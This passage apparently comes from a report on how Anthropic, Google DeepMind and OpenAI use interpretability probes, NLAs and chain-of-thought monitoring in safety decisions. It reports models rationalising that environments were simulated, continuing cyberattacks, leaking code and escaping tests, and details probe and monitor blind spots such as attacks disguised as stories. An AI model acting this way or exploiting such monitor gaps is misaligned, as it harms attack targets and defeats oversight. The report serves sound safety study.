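- Mythos 5 called its environment simulated during 234 actions. In 44 of them, or 19%, the NLA's explanation indicated that the environment was real.
- The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.
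- When researchers asked Mythos 5 about its actions and it replied that they were harmless, the NLA consistently suggested that it was rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers, or 4%.

These effects are small, and NLAs sometimes produce false statements. The signs of rationalising are also ambiguous, because the model was writing an argument for continuing. An NLA that described it as "building a justification" might only have been summarising the text.

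The researchers tried to deal with this problem in a study of another incident, involving an unreleased model. 225 of the model's 300 answers stated that it would not attack a real target, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway. The NLA output consistently suggested rationalising in 10 of the 210, and never reliably did so when the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If the comparison used only the other 15 answers, however, finding no cases would mean little, because a rate of 10 in 210 predicts fewer than one case in 15.

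Anthropic says only that the internal evidence "weakly suggests" a mismatch between what the models wrote and their internal state. It trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because its researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The NLAs added supporting evidence, but Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased would stand without them.

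The remedies also came from other kinds of work. Anthropic added tests based on the incidents and built monitors that stop a model from leaving its test environment. It had removed from Mythos 5's training some exercises that rewarded models for accepting that a task was impossible. When researchers trained a version with a wider range of such exercises, it averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake.

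Interpretability had already produced a warning about similar behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of episodes in which a model searched for login details and leaked confidential code, reports that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes. Anthropic had described reckless actions like these by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, but its checks before release did not reveal how severe the problem was in Mythos 5.

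### Probes in production

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have more direct influence over what happens to a user's request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues, including Neel Nanda, trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses in public versions of Gemini. These probes require little extra compute because they use activations that Gemini already calculates.

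The main difficulty was long prompts. A basic linear probe scores every token and takes the average, so harmless text can dilute the score of a short harmful request. If 10 tokens score 5 and another 990 score 0, the average is 0.05. When the researchers hid attacks in very long prompts full of code, this kind of probe missed 99% of them.

The probe they selected looks at ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result:

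score = max over windows of (Σ *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σ *α*ⱼ)

Here *v*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, and *α*ⱼ is its learned attention weight. If the ten harmful tokens in the example are next to each other, the result is 5 instead of 0.05. This probe missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts.

The researchers compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they asked to judge the same prompts.

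| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
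| Overall weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The overall figure gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts, because nearly all of Gemini's users are harmless. On this measure the probe did slightly worse than Flash, though the uncertainty was large enough to call them comparable. The probe was over 10,000 times cheaper to run. The best arrangement used the probe for the clear cases and the language model for the rest. One such combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

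Kramár and colleagues caution that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defences. They also tested the methods only on prompts, not on Gemini's replies. The error rates come from their test data, so the accuracy of the probes now running in Gemini is unknown. It is also unknown what Google does when a probe raises an alarm.

Another company's results suggest that probes can detect misuse better than a separate model reading the text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI built a probe for one of the company's models. With both methods set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. They had trained the probe on over a million labelled passages, which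 may explain part of its advantage. Running it on an extra chip reduced the system's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

Anthropic's filters against cyber misuse also seem to include probes. When Anthropic ran the filters on three of the incidents, it reported "probe classifier scores" that flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each. A single flag is enough to end a session, so the filters would have stopped the attacks. They were not running because they flag too much of the work in a cybersecurity test.

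The probes these companies run in production are the strongest evidence that they act on information from inside their models, but weaker evidence that they rely on understanding those models. As Sam Marks points out, a probe used only as a classifier is ordinary machine learning.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring

OpenAI relies heavily on its models' written reasoning, both to monitor its largest training runs and to investigate incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. It paused internal access to a model for long tasks because of what the model had done. It is unclear how much weight OpenAI gives to evidence from activations in its system cards and safety reviews.

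Written reasoning has an advantage over activations because people outside the company can read it. In a follow-up letter about the incidents, the office of US Rep. Casar listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including what the models' reasoning traces showed. A lawmaker would have more trouble judging an NLA's explanation or a probe's score.

This advantage may not last. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) examines how companies could lose their ability to audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents. It draws on 25 interviews with experts, so it is mainly informed judgement about the future. OpenAI has measured a decline directly, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

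Companies also lack a good way to check whether a model's reasoning is honest. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, it had no usable test of this because its best earlier tests relied on kinds of misbehaviour that newer models no longer showed. Anthropic expected the model's reasoning to be reasonably faithful but could not measure this.

The Mythos 5 incident shows how misleading a model's written reasoning can be. Anthropic gave the transcript to a monitor, another AI model that reads both the reasoning and the actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because Mythos 5's reasoning had led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

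But in the incident with the unreleased model, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written in its reasoning about the harm it was causing. A company that stopped reading the chain of thought would miss cases like this one, so running the monitor both with and without the reasoning seems safer than choosing one.

If chain of thought becomes less reliable, companies will need white-box methods more, but those methods may not be ready. Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet trust its own monitors as a main defence. After the chain of thought misled the company's investigators in July, they still trusted it more than the NLAs.

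### Could the evidence have changed the decision?

The last column of the table is partly a matter of judgement, because the companies do not appear to have said in advance which interpretability results would stop a release.

| Company | Tool | Decision it informed | Could it have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SAE features and activation steering | Whether Sonnet 4.5's safety tests were good enough to support its release | Yes, if misbehaviour had risen far above that of earlier models; the limit is unknown |
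| Anthropic | NLAs | The misalignment rating in the August 2026 Risk Report | Unknown; most of the evidence was behavioural |
| Anthropic | NLAs and the template lens | The explanation of the cybersecurity incidents | Probably not; other methods supported the same conclusion |
| Anthropic | Probes, apparently | Whether to block a session that may involve cyber misuse | Yes, when switched on |
| Google DeepMind | Probes | How to handle a prompt that may ask for help with a cyberattack | Yes, for individual prompts; the exact response is unknown |
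| Google DeepMind | Any white-box method | Whether to release a Gemini model | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Oversight of its largest training runs | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Any white-box method | Unknown | Unknown |
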